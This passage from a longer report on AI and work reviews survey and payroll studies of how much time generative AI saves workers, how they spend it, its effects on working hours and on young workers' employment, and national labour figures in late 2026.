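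Norway only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, so their government still needs them. Pensioners are a closer case. Few of them could hurt the economy by withholding their labour, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large sums and hesitate to cut them. Their votes evidently influence governments even without economic leverage. But workers expect to grow old, and many have parents who depend on a pension, so pensioners have allies with economic leverage. People without work under broad automation might have few such allies.

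In Alaska, elections have protected a payment that people do nothing to earn, but voters have not been able to set its size. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the state's oil dividend by about half when oil income fell. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it in full. The legislature refused to pay that much, and the 2019 dividend was roughly half of what the old formula would have given.

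Elections are an independent check only if the loser leaves office, and that has depended on officials and soldiers who would refuse an order to ignore the result. Leverage over a government therefore includes such refusals as well as strikes and taxes, and automating the police and the army could matter more for democracy than automating offices. Citizens are in a stronger position if they secure income and ownership rights while governments still need their work. This is urgent in the United States, where the government relies heavily on taxing pay. Italo Colantone, one of the researchers who studied robots and the radical right, told Bocconi University that automation has an advantage over import competition because firms that install robots tend to be successful, so there is at least money to share.

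## Measurements of time saved by AI at work

Whether AI shortens people's working weeks or puts them out of work depends first on what happens to the hours it saves. Suppose an office worker used to spend three hours a week writing a report and now spends two with help from a chatbot. She could use the spare hour to write more reports, do other tasks, rest at her desk or go home early. Her employer could also decide that it needs fewer workers. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to measure which of these is happening, and so far most workers seem to spend the saved time on other tasks.

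### How much time AI saves

Every quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about *generative AI*, software that produces text, images or code on request. They ask people who used it for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and they count all other workers as saving no time. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), published in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The latter is about 45 minutes of the average American work week of 34.4 hours.

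Most of the increase came from new users. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. These users save an average of about 5.5 percent of their working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* had earlier estimated 5.4 percent. Savings per user barely changed even though the tools improved a great deal, possibly because the new users are light users who pull the average down. A third of daily users save at least four hours a week, compared with about a tenth of people who use AI on only one day.

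In a summer 2026 survey of 20,275 American workers, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026, *AI and Time at Work*) found that the 9 percent who saved eight or more hours a week with AI accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Fifty-five percent did not use AI regularly. Eight hours equals the extra day off in the four-day-week trials, so about one worker in eleven would already have a four-day week if the savings turned into time off. Among workers with graduate degrees, 59 percent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent of high school graduates.

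Lazer and colleagues recruited people online rather than at random, which may overstate how many use AI heavily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a March survey in which 15 percent of workers who had used AI in the past week saved more than four hours, 10 percent saved no time and 3 percent needed extra time.

### What workers do with the saved time

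Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked how long people were at work each week and how much of that time they spent working, excluding breaks. Each person picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each task took. Among the 37 percent who had used AI for work in the past week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of users saved almost no time, while a few cut their time by more than 20 percent.

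On average, about 70 percent of a user's time savings came from a single task. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8 percent less time and preparing teaching materials took 9.8 percent less, but handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer. These uneven savings help explain why AI can save a lot of time in an experiment on one task but only a few percent of an ordinary week.

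Suh and Oh also asked people to rate how much they now produced, counting their output before AI as 100. Those who had saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on breaks and other leisure, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure at work.

Their own figures don't quite support that. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 points is about half an hour, or only a third of the time saved. The rest must have gone to other tasks or to shorter days. A correlation near zero also can't show whether average output rose, because it compares users with one another. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, perhaps because they were still learning to use AI, as Suh and Oh suggest, or because the question confused them.

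The survey is more informative about whether AI makes work better. Suh and Oh asked which tasks gave people a sense of achievement. If AI does the dull tasks, people can spend more time on the ones they value, but AI may also take over the tasks they value. The share of time people spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Users who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when they produced no more. Users who had saved 10 percent of their time rated the change in their satisfaction about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from -5 to 5, than those who had saved nothing.

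Saved time may also come with a loss of status, one of the latent benefits of work. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about how they expected AI to change their jobs. Software and health workers expected better hours but feared that others would think AI was doing most of their work. Restaurant and bar staff expected the same hours but more prestige. The sample is small, so the interviews can only suggest what to look for.

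The best evidence on what happens to the time comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, analysed answers from about 25,000 people in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, teachers and software developers. In late 2024, 85 percent of users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30 percent said they spent more time on the task AI had sped up. Fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

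As with the washing machine, some of the time saved went into new work that AI created. Over a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and rules. Teachers now try to detect homework that students wrote with AI, and a tenth of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them more work.

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to monthly government records of hours and earnings up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no effect on hours or earnings. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent, so Danish users can't have taken all of that time as shorter paid hours.

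The Danish result is still compatible with the historical pattern. At the long-run elasticity of about -0.15, a 3 percent gain in productivity would shorten hours by less than half a percent, too little for the study to detect. The 2.2 percent that Americans were saving by mid-2026 would shorten the average week by only about seven minutes. The records may also miss salaried workers who leave early without telling anyone.

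One obstacle to shorter hours is that workers can speed up their email on their own but need their colleagues to shorten a meeting. In a randomised trial described in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), the economist Eleanor Wiske Dillon and colleagues gave half of 6,000 workers an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, or 25 percent less, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

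Many people also stay at work longer than their tasks require. In Schawbel's 2018 survey, 45 percent of employees thought they could easily do their job in five hours a day if they were not interrupted, yet many worked more than 40 hours a week. For them, an hour saved by AI adds to the spare time they already have at work.

### Longer days for people who use AI

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) find in *AI and the Extended Workday* that AI lengthens the working day. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT, the working week of people in an occupation three-quarters of the way up this scale increased by 3.75 hours relative to that of people in an occupation one-quarter of the way up. The extra work came mostly out of time for relaxing, socialising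 and travel, rather than screen time. If this is right, AI has so far reduced the time people spend on activities that the civic-renewal scenario depends on.

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the longer hours. People may work more because AI makes each hour more productive. Employers may also use AI to monitor staff more closely. During the pandemic, hours did rise more in jobs that people could do from home and that were more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, workers may lack the bargaining power to turn the gains into free time. The increase was larger where a few employers dominated hiring and where firms competed hard for customers, which is consistent with this explanation.

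ChatGPT alone is unlikely to have added 3.75 hours to the work week. The diaries cover only about a year after its release, and even in late 2024 fewer than three in ten American workers used AI for their job in a given week. If half the people in an exposed occupation had used it, each would have had to work more than seven extra hours a week, several times what a typical user saves. Office work was still changing after the pandemic, and other changes in the same occupations probably explain part of the increase, so the estimate is more plausible in direction than in size.

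More recent data come from software activity records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked developers at one company as they adopted AI. By April 2026 they were active on 13 percent more days and submitted 59 percent more code changes per active day, so most of the gain came from higher daily output. Weekend and off-hours activity also rose. According to the study, such records overstate working time because each additional code change leaves another timestamp.

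The newest study of hours, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), appeared in late October. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed 9,140 knowledge workers, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). But the study compares different people, and those with long days may simply have more use for AI. An earlier ActivTrak report from 2026 also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the longer days. Among 163,638 employees, 80 percent of whom used AI tools, the working day had become 2 percent shorter, according to HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*. If AI added up to 90 minutes to each user's day, the average should have risen as AI spread. The earlier report also found over 40 percent more weekend work, so work may be spreading across the week even as the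 typical day shortens.

Employers may fill the saved time by expecting more work. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. In an October poll of Americans who work on computers, paid for by the time-tracking company Hubstaff, 46 percent of AI users said they were expected to handle more work, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026).

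### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who is compared | Source of data | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | Users with their own past | Workers' estimates | June 2025 | 3.8% less time on tasks, more breaks |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users with similar non-users | Official records | December 2024 | No change in paid hours, to within 2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations | Time diaries | 2023 | 3.75 more hours a week |
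| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Developers with their own past | Activity timestamps | April 2026 | 13% more active days |
| ActivTrak | Users with non-users | Monitoring software | Published October 2026 | Workdays up to 90 minutes longer |

Some of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A Korean worker can finish a task faster while her paid hours stay the same, just as a Danish worker's did. Surveys also usually ask how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, and the answers can include hours that nobody ever had free. Someone who uses AI to summarise ten documents she would otherwise have left unread may correctly report that the work would have taken five more hours without it. Those five hours represent extra output, so they will not show up as time off.

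Because averages can hide changes among the few people who save the most time, Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at daily users, and found no change in their hours or earnings either. But they were studying the chatbots of 2024, which mostly helped with parts of a task. In a 2026 survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, workers said they saved time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI helped with a part, and on 53 percent of those where it did most or all of the work. The Danish result may therefore not hold for tools that can take over whole tasks.

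All of the surveys cover only people with jobs, so they leave out anyone who lost a job to AI or never got one. In the Epoch AI survey, 20 percent of respondents said that AI now did at least one task they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. In those cases, the time saved was the colleague's or contractor's.

### Young people in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may be reducing employment for some people concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown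 at the same rate as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more off. The decline is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to help them do the tasks themselves. One possible reason is that AI can replace new graduates' textbook knowledge more easily than the judgement that comes with experience.

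Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations also began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is evidence against higher borrowing costs as the cause.

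Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. AI could still have contributed, because firms may hire less when they expect to use AI or when they lose business to competitors that use it. The Danish data also end in 2024, before the American gap reached its present size. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

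### National figures in late 2026

AI has so far made little visible difference to national figures. In November 2026, 59.3 percent of American adults had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily. Unemployment is low partly because people have left the labour force, which shrank by a million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Some economists see a shortage of workers rather than jobs. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong", even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs.

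AI's contribution to productivity is probably still small. The time it saved rose from 1.8 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. If people had turned all their saved time into output, this rise would have added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in output per hour. That would matter if it continued, but it is much smaller than the slowdown in American productivity growth after the postwar decades.

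Workers did not gain from higher pay either. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. Labour's share of national income falls when real hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour, so it probably fell over the year unless output per hour also fell. But wages leave out benefits, and one year is a short time.

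### Signs of a break with the past

If AI came to save 10 percent of work time, the historical elasticity implies that the working week would shorten by only about half an hour. A fall of several hours within a few years, with steady monthly pay and no recession, would break from the past pattern and support the shared-leisure scenario.

Fewer jobs would point towards the idleness scenario, particularly if the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work fell while output kept growing. An earlier sign would be the employment gap among young workers spreading to experienced ones, or firms laying people off rather than just hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had changed how many young workers they employed but not their basic pay. Falling pay in exposed occupations would suggest that machines were beginning to limit wages, as they do in some models of broad automation.

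The answers to the Danish question about saved time could also change. In 2024 most users had other tasks to move on to, and many of the new tasks involved checking AI output. If AI could do the checking too, people might save more time but have less work to fill it with, and the share who move on to other tasks would fall.
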